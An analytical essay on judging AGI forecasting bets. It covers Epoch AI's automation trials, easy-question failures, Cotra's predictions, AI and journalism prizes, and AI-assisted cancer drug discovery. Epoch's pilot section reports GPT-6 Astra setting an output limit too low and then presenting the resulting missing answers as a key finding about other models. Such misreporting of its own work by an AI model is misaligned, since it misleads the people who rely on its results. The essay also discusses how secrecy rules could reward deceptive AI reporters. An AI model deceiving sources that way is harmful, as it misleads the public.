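The systems behind the feats of 2026 are much broader than Deep Blue or AlphaFold. Claude, which worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can also write a cover letter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A sceptic can no longer explain such results as the work of a program that does only one thing, and has to argue instead that a system with broad but uneven abilities could achieve them while lacking much of what people mean by general intelligence.

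Some of the evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and tried to automate its own jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work by the standard it applies to people, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

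The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

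Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index days earlier (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

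Epoch's test is somewhat harsh on AI. Most adults would fail its tasks too, so an AI's failure is weak evidence against AGI if the standard is an ordinary person, but much stronger evidence if the standard is a drop-in remote worker. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the list will contain only tasks that AI can't yet do, however capable AI becomes.

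AI has shown similar weaknesses in other tests of open-ended work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

Mollick (2026) is more impressed, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. When he asked Fable to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and produced a plan he would have been pleased to get from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether it could run the business. He also asked it to recreate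 a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

### Failures at easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that models still make plenty of simple errors, especially with pictures, whereas Mollick thinks the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. The researchers gave 18 models 544 easy questions. For one question, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front had no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and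 the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16, mathematics and algorithms | 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
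| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position or direction in a picture, or miscounted objects. In another 8%, they answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. More time to think helped a lot with mathematics but very little with pictures. When the researchers reduced one Google model's reasoning effort, its score for 16 out of 16 fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

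These numbers exaggerate the models' weaknesses, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept those that at least three of them had solved. On the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. The people were not required to get 16 out of 16. If their mistakes were independent, one person would have a 68% chance (0.908⁴) of getting even four such questions right.

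People and models also differed in which questions they found hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were among their worst at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Kelly and colleagues compared somewhat different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is meaningful. But inferring general ability from a feat relies on people and AI finding roughly the same things hard. A person who can prove theorems can almost certainly count mugs, but a judge has to check whether an AI that proves theorems can do so too.

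Models are also uneven across the subjects they are best at. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. That gap is small, though, and some of the larger ones are closing quickly. Fable 5.2 got 16 out of 16 on 74% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, compared with 50% for the previous version.

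A forecaster can add the failures to the calculation. Suppose that a non-general system is ten times as likely as an AGI to show weaknesses like these. If a non-general system had a 2% chance of achieving the feat, the odds of AGI after the feat were 7.5 to 1. The failures divide those odds by ten, which lowers the probability of AGI to 43%. If the chance was 30%, the probability falls to about 5%. The factor of ten is invented. Blind people are generally intelligent, so someone who thinks an AGI can also have poor eyesight should use a much smaller factor.

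### Tasks that are easy to specify

A good resolution criterion has to be easy to check, and this probably makes it easier for AI to meet. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Mathematics is well suited to this because a proof assistant can check every step of a proof. Planning a wedding is harder to train this way because no program can check whether the guests enjoyed it.

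Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are a small test of whether success at one hard task shows general ability. In January she chose two milestones in each of five areas, one that she gave AI about an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. In August she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The results for mathematics and event planning were very different, although she had given the milestones in both areas similar chances.

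| Cotra's chance in January | Mathematics | Planning an event |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done, with several perfect scores | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear |
| About 20% | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish: done "in spirit" | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

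Cotra thought that AI had every ability needed for the child's party, but she knew of no documented example and suspected that setting up the software might be more trouble and expense than the party is worth. For the wedding, the lack of a known example is better evidence of missing abilities, because people would pay for that service and she would expect to have heard about the first one. She thought that poor reliability and judgment would be serious problems in a project of that size. She noted in a footnote that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this made them "disproportionately easier for AI systems".

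Epoch's results fit the same pattern. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment. Hong and colleagues say benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is partly because they use tasks that are easy to grade.

The clearer the condition of a bet, the less the bettors will argue about whether an AI has met it, but the more likely a non-general system is to meet it. Proving a named theorem is about as clear as a condition can be, so a non-general system may be more likely to do that than to win a journalism prize, although most people would find the theorem far harder. A bettor could compensate by adding a task that is difficult to grade, as the Brundage bet does with its books and screenplays, and paying a panel to grade it.

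### Many attempts

An AI can also achieve a feat by luck if it gets enough attempts. Suppose that somebody enters 500 AI-written articles for journalism prizes, and that each has a 0.5% chance of winning. The chance of at least one win is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%.

The headline would report that an AI had won a journalism prize, without mentioning the 499 or so articles that lost. The calculation assumes that the entries succeed or fail independently. If they all had the same flaw and every jury disliked it, the chance of a win would be lower.

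A win is much weaker evidence of general ability when the AI has made many attempts. If the forecaster from the start of the section thinks a non-general system has a 0.5% chance of winning with a single entry, a win on one entry raises the probability of AGI from 20% to 97%. With 500 entries, a non-general system has a 92% chance of winning at least once and an AGI would be almost certain to, so a win raises the probability only to 21%.

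Humanity's First Exam shows with real data that a model can succeed at a task once without being reliable at it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, had a 98.8% chance of giving at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a family of questions, almost the same as the best model. Its chance of getting all 16 right was 18.6%. A test that required only one success would have rated the two models about equally.

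Luck matters much less for some feats than for others. Juries have to choose between many good entries, so a mediocre article will occasionally win a prize. Nobody proves the Riemann hypothesis by luck, and a system with no chance of proving it will still fail after a million attempts. People also submit work for prizes repeatedly, but few reporters can enter 500 articles in a year, as an AI system could. A bet on a prize should therefore require a public list of entries before the results come out, or count the proportion of entries that won.

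### Moving the goalposts

After each feat, some people who had treated it as a test deny that it shows general intelligence. Their critics accuse them of moving the goalposts, as Aaronson did when he complained of a shell game. The accusation is sometimes right, but people can also reasonably conclude from how a system achieved the feat that it took less general ability than they had assumed.

Hofstadter seems to have changed his mind openly. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Anyone could confirm his new view by testing Deep Blue on something other than chess.

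That check is less one-sided for the models of 2026, because they can do many other things. Someone who says that the Riemann proof did not need general ability should be able to name tasks that the same system will fail. If their reason is that computers can easily check proofs, the system should do worse on tasks that are hard to check, as it did at Epoch. If AI starts organising weddings and they then find a new reason why weddings don't count either, they are probably evading the question.

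If success at a feat would be strong evidence for AGI, failure must be at least some evidence against it. Using the numbers from the first example, with a 2% chance of success for a non-general system, a forecaster who sees the deadline pass without the feat should lower the probability of AGI from 20% to about 9%. The reverse also holds. A sceptic who spent years citing AI's inability to prove important theorems can't consistently say that proving one is no evidence of general ability. If they have changed their mind about theorems, they should withdraw the old argument too.

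Marcus does fairly well by this standard. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he says that his goalposts have not moved since May 2023, when he defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Goertzel and Legg approved the definition at the time. He had also told Musk in 2022 that one or two successes out of five would not be enough, so when he denied that the Riemann proof meant AGI, he was applying a rule he had already published. But his definition is vague, which leaves him a lot of discretion. The best models are arguably already as reliable as people on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, and he could still say that they are unreliable at something else.

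Marcus also accuses enthusiasts of moving the goalposts closer, for instance by defining AGI in terms of profits. He writes that if $100 billion in profits were enough, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. He says that some people define AGI as whatever current models do, and that others write about its consequences without defining it. An enthusiast who announces AGI after a feat should therefore face the same questions as a sceptic who denies it. The enthusiast should be able to say which failures would have changed their mind, and whether they would have accepted those failures as evidence before the feat.

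## A journalism prize won under a pen name

Winning a journalism prize is an attractive test because it is harder to train for than producing a mathematical proof. The test's value depends largely on what the pen name conceals and from whom.

### What the pen name is for

The pen name keeps the jury from knowing that an AI wrote the article. If the byline were "GPT-6", some jurors might mark the article down for that reason, and others might vote for it because its win would be a historic first. Under an ordinary name, the article has to win for the same reasons as any other entry.

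A pen name only partly blinds the judging, because journalism juries usually know who wrote an article and where it appeared. Pulitzer jurors read the work as the public saw it. LA Press Club's *Call for Entries* (2026) states that bylines for its 2026 regional awards "need not be concealed", since the judging takes place outside the area. An AI published in a famous newspaper may therefore benefit from the newspaper's reputation, whatever the byline.

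A pen name makes the test fairer by keeping the jury from knowing that the reporter is an AI, but it can also deceive people who don't need to be kept unaware, such as officials the reporter calls. An official may well ask who is calling. An honest AI would say it was an AI, and the secret might not last until the judging. Strictly requiring secrecy would favour deceptive systems, which was also the objection to requiring a Turing test in Reeves's market on AGI.

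### What prize-winning reporting takes

Entrants for a Pulitzer have to explain how the subject came to light, what obstacles they overcame and whether they used any innovative techniques. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Journalism Submission Guidelines, Requirements and FAQs* also mentions "general cussedness", meaning persisting with a story when people refuse to cooperate. The George Polk Awards, another leading American prize, favour original investigations that require digging and bring results.

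AI already helps with some of this work. The table gives examples from Pulitzer winners and finalists, reported by Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024), The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* and 凤凰网's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026).

| Prize year | Newsroom | What the AI did | What people did |
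|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | City Bureau and Invisible Institute | Found 54 allegations related to missing persons in Chicago police misconduct files | 200 volunteers labelled files to train it, and reporters used the 54 cases as a guide |
| 2024 | New York Times | Searched satellite images of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs | Marked example craters and removed false matches such as shadows, leaving over 200 |
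| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Summarised county records page by page and helped to pick out past floods | Built the program that collected the records, after a flood in Texas |
| 2026 | Minnesota Star Tribune | Translated an attacker's diary written in imitation Cyrillic | Language experts checked the translation |
| 2026 | New York Times | Checked how reporters had classified cryptocurrency enforcement cases | Read and sorted more than 10,000 documents over several months |

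In all five cases, people picked the subject and gave the AI the material to work through. A current system could probably do more of this work alone. In Mollick's test, Claude Fable 5.2 read the agendas of 201 local governments to plan a business, a task fairly similar to the Journal's search. But the Journal's reporters already knew they were writing about floods. An AI working alone would have to notice that something in thousands of dull minutes was worth pursuing, and Epoch AI's trials suggest that models are still poor at picking out the key findings.

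An AI that can send email can also ask a government for public records, but it would find confidential material harder to get. The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology, according to The Decoder, but somebody had to leak them first. The Washington Post won the 2026 public service prize for "piercing the veil of secrecy" around the overhaul of federal agencies, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Pulitzer Prizes*. Officials who talk about such things may lose their jobs, so they want to know who will protect their names. A human reporter can promise to go to jail rather than reveal a source, but an AI's promise is less reliable if its developer records every conversation and a court can order the developer to hand over the records.

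Some reporting also requires somebody to be at the scene. Several of the 2025 Pulitzers went to coverage of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, and Axios' *2025 Pulitzer winners for journalism* (2025) said that year's prizes underscored the value of being present. An AI could pay someone to attend an event with a camera, but if that person notices the important detail, they have done part of the reporting.

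Before a newspaper accuses anyone of a crime, its lawyers normally check the article. An AI could compare each sentence with the evidence, but the publisher would still be responsible if the accusation was false, so a person would have to approve the article. Allowing this review seems fair, because human winners get the same help.

An investigation based on public documents therefore looks like the most plausible way for an AI working alone to win a reporting prize. Opinion writing might be easier, because a Pulitzer entry can rest on analysis instead of original reporting, so an AI could win without talking to anyone. A bet that specifies only "a Pulitzer Prize" would also count a prize for opinion writing.

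### What entrants must disclose

Starting with the 2024 prizes, the Pulitzer board required entrants to disclose AI use. According to Nieman Lab's *Five of this year's Pulitzer finalists are AI-powered* (2024), five of the 45 finalists, chosen from about 1,200 entries, disclosed it, and two of those five won. Most of the five had used machine learning for investigation rather than a chatbot. The board never considered restricting AI, because it didn't want to discourage newsrooms from trying new technology.

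In 2026 a record eight finalists, including five winners, disclosed using AI. If there were again 45 finalists including the winners, the share disclosing AI use rose from 11% in 2024 to 18% in 2026.

Under the 2026 rules, the Pulitzer Prizes ask entrants to describe any AI tools they used in researching, reporting or telling the story. Photographers must attest that they used none. Writing has no such ban, but Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, gave "writing and editing stories" as an example of where AI might not be appropriate. 凤凰网 reports her remark more firmly, as saying that entries should not rely on AI for writing or editing. The difference matters to a bettor because an AI-written article might be unwelcome or might be ineligible. The Pulitzers will extend disclosure to books from next year, and they already ask composers whether they used AI and what it contributed.

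The Polk Awards took a similar course. In 2024 their curator, John Darnton, told Nieman Lab that he would "look askance" at an entry in which generative AI was essential, because most investigations rely on moral judgment, which he would not trust to an AI. He was leaning towards disclosure, with the judges asking follow-up questions if needed. For work published in 2026, The George Polk Awards' *Submitting a Nomination* requires the cover letter to note whether generative AI "played a major role" and explain why and to what extent. An AI that did all the reporting would clearly have played a major role.

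The pen name is meant to hide that an AI did the work, but the entrant must disclose this to the organisers or break the rules when entering. The AI could win honestly under a pen name only if the organisers agreed to keep the disclosure from everyone who votes.

### Who could enter

Anyone may submit an article for a Pulitzer, but it must have appeared in an American newspaper, magazine, wire service or news site that publishes regularly. The Polks also accept work from foreign outlets if it is in English and has appeared in the United States. So an AI would first have to get an editor to publish its article.

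Neither prize's rules mention pen names, but the Pulitzers require a biography, a picture and contact details for every individual journalist an entry names, and approve each entrant's account by hand (The Pulitzer Prizes, 2026). An AI's owners would have to invent a person or ask a real one to pose as the author. False details can also expose a fabricator. In 1981 Janet Cooke of the Washington Post won a Pulitzer for an article about an eight-year-old heroin addict. Errors in her published biography led her editors to question her, and she admitted she had made the child up. The newspaper returned the prize.

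A newspaper could avoid naming an individual by entering for the public service prize, which goes to the organisation, but it would still have to answer the question about AI.

A prize can also go to work whose author is unknown. The Polks gave an award to the video of the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, who was shot during the Iranian protests of 2009. Esfandiari notes in *Iranians Who Filmed Neda's Death Win Top Award* that it was the first time they had honoured anonymous work. CJR's *The "Brave Bystander" Effect* (2010) quotes Darnton as saying, "We don't know who took it or who uploaded it." The video is only a partial precedent for an AI reporter, because viewers could see what had happened, whereas readers of an investigation have to trust that the author spoke to the people in it.

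### Margaux Blanchard

Somebody has already used a pen name to publish articles that were probably written by AI, though none of them won a prize. Tobitt (2025) describes the case in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, written for the trade publication Press Gazette. From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran freelance features under the name Margaux Blanchard. Wired ran a story about couples marrying in Minecraft, Business Insider ran two personal essays about being a parent, and Index on Censorship ran an article about journalists in Guatemala.

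In August Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine Dispatch, an article about Gravemont, a fictional town in Colorado. Blanchard described it as a former mining town where investigators trained with real corpses. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for him. He couldn't find the town online and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard claimed to have done interviews, filed public records requests and confirmed the story with a former miner. When Furedi asked to see the records requests, Blanchard ignored the question.

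Press Gazette then tried to trace the people in the published articles. It could not find, for example, the Chicago "digital celebrant" who supposedly conducted weddings online. Wired had taken its story down in May, about two weeks after publication. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that an unusual payment request had exposed the writer. Business Insider removed its two essays within hours of Press Gazette's questions.

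Nobody has identified Blanchard or proved that an AI wrote the articles. Index on Censorship concluded only that its article "appears to have been written by AI". A person may have chosen the subjects, prompted a chatbot and collected the payments that at least two of the publications made, so the case is poor evidence of what an AI can do alone.

The Minecraft story is evidence of how easily invented reporting can pass for good reporting. Mashable called it a "charming feature" before Wired withdrew it. A writer who invents sources can give them the right job and the right quotation, while an honest reporter has to use what people actually said. Since a prize jury doesn't normally repeat the interviews, it might even prefer the invented version. An AI that won this way would have shown that it could write convincing fiction, which is not what the prize is supposed to test.

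Furedi thought a fake writer could get away with an opinion piece, or perhaps an article about online life, but not with reporting from a real place. "You can't make up a place," he said. That is a reason to prefer reporting whose places and documents a judge can check, although a careful fabricator would set the story in a real town.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The closest case to an AI winning a prize is in fiction. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize awards £2,500 to each of five regional winners for unpublished stories. For 2026, readers and then five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five, according to The Free Press. *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal* (AI News, 2026) reports that the literary magazine Granta published the winning stories on May 12.

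Within days, readers became suspicious of the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. Mollick wrote on May 18 that a story that looked "100% AI generated" had won, and called it "a Turing Test of sorts". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes how his post spread. The evidence was mostly stylistic habits and a result from Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. According to a summary of the affair, *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal*, Pangram also flagged a second winning story as fully AI-generated and a third as partly so.

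Three flags among five stories are unlikely to be a coincidence if the detector makes independent mistakes. Suppose that it wrongly flags a fraction f of stories by people, and that people wrote all five. The chance of at least three flags is

10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵.

That chance is about one in 100,000 if f is 1%, and still under 1% if f is 10%. But the detector's mistakes may well not be independent. The same judges chose all five stories, and if they like a kind of lyrical prose that the detector mistakes for AI writing, it could wrongly flag several of the stories. The calculation also doesn't show which of the three stories, if any, an AI wrote.

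Neither the foundation that awards the prize nor Granta had reached a definite conclusion about the allegations, according to Feedbagel's *AI authorship allegations cast doubt on Commonwealth short story prize winner*. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that the judges may have rewarded a case of "AI plagiarism", but "perhaps we never will know".

Even if an author confessed to using AI, that alone would not show how much of the work the AI did. The author might have asked for one story and submitted it unchanged, or generated fifty, kept the best and rewritten the ending. Nobody knows how many of the losing entries came from an AI either, so we can't tell whether AI stories did better than human ones. A short story also needs no documents or interviews. If an AI did write one of the winners, it showed that it could handle the writing part of a reporter's job, which language models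 were already best at.

### Wins that nobody hears about

If a bet had depended on whether an AI won a Commonwealth prize, a judge would probably have had to rule "no" for lack of proof, even if one had. A bet on a secret win resolves "yes" only if the AI wins and the win is discovered in time. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning a reporting prize by the deadline, and a win has a 40% chance of being discovered by then, the chance of a "yes" is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

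Silence is correspondingly weak evidence. If the deadline passes with no news, the probability that an AI has secretly won is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 0.18/0.88 = 20%.

A forecaster who would treat a definite failure as evidence against AGI should adjust much less here. The chance of discovery also depends on who knows the secret. An AI company would probably want to announce the win, while a newspaper that might lose its prize and its readers' trust would rather keep quiet.

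### Which prize

The standard of the prize matters too, and the odds of winning are a poor guide to it. About one Pulitzer entry in 80 won a prize in 2024, compared with about one Commonwealth story in 1,560 in 2026. The Commonwealth prize isn't necessarily twenty times as hard to win, because every Pulitzer entry has already got past an editor and somebody thought it was worth the $75 fee. The Los Angeles Press Club's rules provide for categories with fewer than three entries, in which the judges decide whether anyone deserves an award, so an AI might win one by beating a single rival.

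Limits on entries help only a little with the problem of many attempts. In each Pulitzer category, a news organisation may submit three entries on its own, but an AI company that worked with 50 news organisations could submit 150, so the limit has to apply to the AI.

### A draft criterion

The following wording deals with most of these problems.

> The answer is yes if, by December 31, 2030, the organisers announce a Pulitzer Prize for Investigative, Explanatory, Local, National or International Reporting, or a George Polk Award for written reporting, for an article that meets all of these conditions. One AI system must have chosen the subject, gathered the evidence, conducted the interviews and written the text. People may have helped only by carrying out physical errands that the system specified and by giving the article the outlet's usual legal and factual checks. Nobody who voted on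 the prize may have known that an AI had done the work, but somebody in the prize office without a vote must have known. Before the entry deadline, the developer must have given an independent auditor the system's full records and a list of every prize entry based on its work that year, with no more than three entries. The auditor must have contacted the people the article quotes, checked its documents, found nothing invented and published these findings by December 31, 2031. If the organisers withdraw the prize only because an AI did the work, the answer is still yes.

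Naming the prizes and categories excludes small regional awards, opinion pieces and photographs. The deadline applies to the announcement because the Pulitzers honour the previous year's work, so an article published in late 2030 would be too late.

"One AI system" can mean several copies of the same model using ordinary software such as a browser, but not a set of specialised programs that people have joined together. The system has to choose the subject because that choice is a large part of what the prize rewards. Its owners may tell it to find an important story, but they may not tell it to look into a particular company's accounts.

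The clause about errands lets an AI without a body report on the physical world. Somebody may photograph a building or collect a box of papers for it. If that person also mentions that the building looked abandoned, and the article relies on that observation, they have contributed reporting and the answer is no. A lawyer may ask the system to remove or support a sentence, but may not rewrite it. The auditor will need the full records to settle borderline cases.

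Keeping the secret only from voters preserves the purpose of the pen name without requiring anyone to lie on the entry form. At the Pulitzers, neither the juries nor the board could know, because the juries nominate finalists and the board picks the winner. Miller, the administrator, had a seat on the board in 2024 and so might not be the right person to tell. Neither prize's published rules provide for a secret disclosure, so the bettors would first need the organisers to agree to one. If the organisers refused, the bettors could pay former jurors to rank the article against that year's finalists with the bylines removed. The bet would then depend on a panel's judgement of "Pulitzer-caliber" work, as in the Brundage bet, and the bettors would lose the advantage of an outside decision.

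Depositing the records early stops a developer from searching past winners for one its system helped with, or from later changing the account of how much people did. The limit of three entries is arbitrary, but it makes a lucky win much less likely than it would be with hundreds.

The auditor repeats the interviews because the jury won't. Some sources will have spoken on condition that nobody else learns their names, so the auditor would have to keep those names confidential too. An article that relies entirely on people who refuse to talk to the auditor could not count. This biases the test towards investigations based on documents, which are also the kind an AI is most likely to manage.

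The extra year gives the auditor time to finish and sets a date after which nobody can keep the bet open by citing a rumour of a secret win. Under the rule on withdrawn prizes, the jury's judgement of the work stands if the organisers object only to the author being a machine. If they find that the system made up a source, the win fails the auditor's test anyway.

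## The discovery of a new cancer treatment

A new cancer treatment looks like a more reliable test than a journalism prize, because a well-written fabrication might persuade a prize jury but can't shrink a tumour. However, the same drug could make "an AI discovers a new cancer treatment" come true in 2027 or in 2040, depending on how the judge interprets the claim.

To "discover" a treatment could mean having the idea, which may take a program a few seconds, or proving it right, which takes years. "New" could describe the molecule, the way it works or only its use. Thalidomide, for example, was an old drug notorious for causing birth defects when doctors found in the late 1990s that it helped people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A "treatment" could be something doctors may prescribe, something that has helped patients in a trial, or any chemical that kills cancer cells in a dish,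 which would include bleach.

### From an idea to an approved drug

Drug developers often start with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive the disease. They design a new molecule that acts on the target, or repurpose an existing drug, and test the candidate in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, they run trials in people and then ask a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

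| Stage | What it is meant to find out | Typical time | Cancer drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, tests in cells and animals | Whether there is a drug worth trying in people | 2.5 to 4 years | |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Whether it is safe, and at what dose | 2.3 years | 48.8% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work | 3.6 years | 24.6% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative | 3.3 years | 47.7% |
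| Regulator's review | Whether doctors may prescribe it | 1.3 years | 92% |

The trade association BIO calculated the success rates, and the times from phase 1 onwards, using drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Its times are averages for all diseases. The time in the first row is an estimate for conventional methods by Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that develops drugs with AI. By these figures, a cancer drug that enters phase 1 wins approval with probability

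0.488 × 0.246 × 0.477 × 0.92 = 5.3%.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats the FDA's rougher figures for the share of drugs that pass each phase, across all diseases, which are 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25% to 30% for phase 3. By these figures, more of the failures happen in phase 3, but a similar share of drugs, 6% or 7%, passes all three phases and reaches the review.

Suppose an AI proposes a new molecule in January 2027, the early work takes three years, and every later step succeeds in the average time.

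| Condition in the bet | When it would be met |
|---|---|
| An AI proposes the drug | January 2027 |
| The drug kills cancer cells in a laboratory | Perhaps late 2027 |
| The first patient takes it | Early 2030 |
| Phase 2 succeeds | Late 2035 |
| Phase 3 succeeds | Early 2039 |
| The FDA approves it | Mid-2040 |

The choice of stage therefore moves the date by more than a decade. It also changes the odds, since only about one in 19 cancer drugs that meet the "first patient" condition will meet the last one.

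A repurposed drug can be quicker because, if doctors already know a safe dose, it may start in phase 2 and reach approval in about eight years. The FDA also sometimes grants a cancer drug accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. It has later withdrawn some of these approvals. Bettors who choose approval as their condition should say whether accelerated approval counts.

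### How far AI has got

Four projects show how differently people use the word "discovery". Only the first two concern cancer.

| Project | What the AI did | What people did | Furthest stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2S-Scale (Google and Yale) | Predicted which of over 4,000 drugs would make tumours more visible to the immune system | Chose the mechanism, designed the search, ran the tests | Human cells |
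| AI co-scientist (Google) | Proposed existing drugs and combinations for a leukaemia | Guided the testing of selected candidates | Human cells |
| Robin (FutureHouse) | Proposed a mechanism and drugs for an eye disease, and analysed the data | Chose the disease, ran the tests, decided when to stop | Human cells |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Ranked targets for a lung disease and generated a molecule | Made and tested the molecules, ran the trials | Phase 3 |

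*Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes C2S-Scale, a language model retrained on biology that treats the gene activity of a single cell as text. The researchers wanted to expose "cold" tumours, which the immune system overlooks, by increasing their cells' antigen presentation, the display of fragments that immune cells recognise. They asked the model for a drug that would do this only where some interferon, an immune-signalling protein, was already present.

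The model picked the drug silmitasertib. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) reports that silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation in laboratory cells and a low dose of interferon alone raised it slightly, but the two together raised it by roughly 50%. The cells were of a type the model had not seen in training, which makes the prediction more impressive. But nobody yet knows whether a 50% increase would be enough for a patient's immune system to attack the tumour. Azizi and Perozzi also don't report how many of the model's other suggestions they tested, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model is right.

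Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on the Gemini model, proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, some of which worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this case to show how a claim can go beyond its evidence. The paper accepts that the AI generated candidates and that selected ones had anti-tumour activity in specific cell lines, under expert guidance, but it rejects the claim that the AI discovered new leukaemia treatments. Someone who bet on AI finding "a promising candidate" could therefore claim to have won in 2025, but a bet on a treatment would still be open.

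Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, left much more of the thinking to their system. They gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and chose one, helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. People tested the top five. One worked, so Robin proposed an experiment on gene activity and a second round of drugs, and people tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribed for glaucoma.

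Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. A bet that required the drug to at least double the clearing would therefore have resolved "yes" under Robin's analysis but "no" under the human one. The paper's abstract describes ripasudil as "a novel treatment", although the evidence came from cells in a dish. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reviews several such systems, calls the result a "real, validated discovery". That is fair if "validated" means that the drug did what Robin predicted in cells, but the result doesn't show that the drug improves patients' sight.

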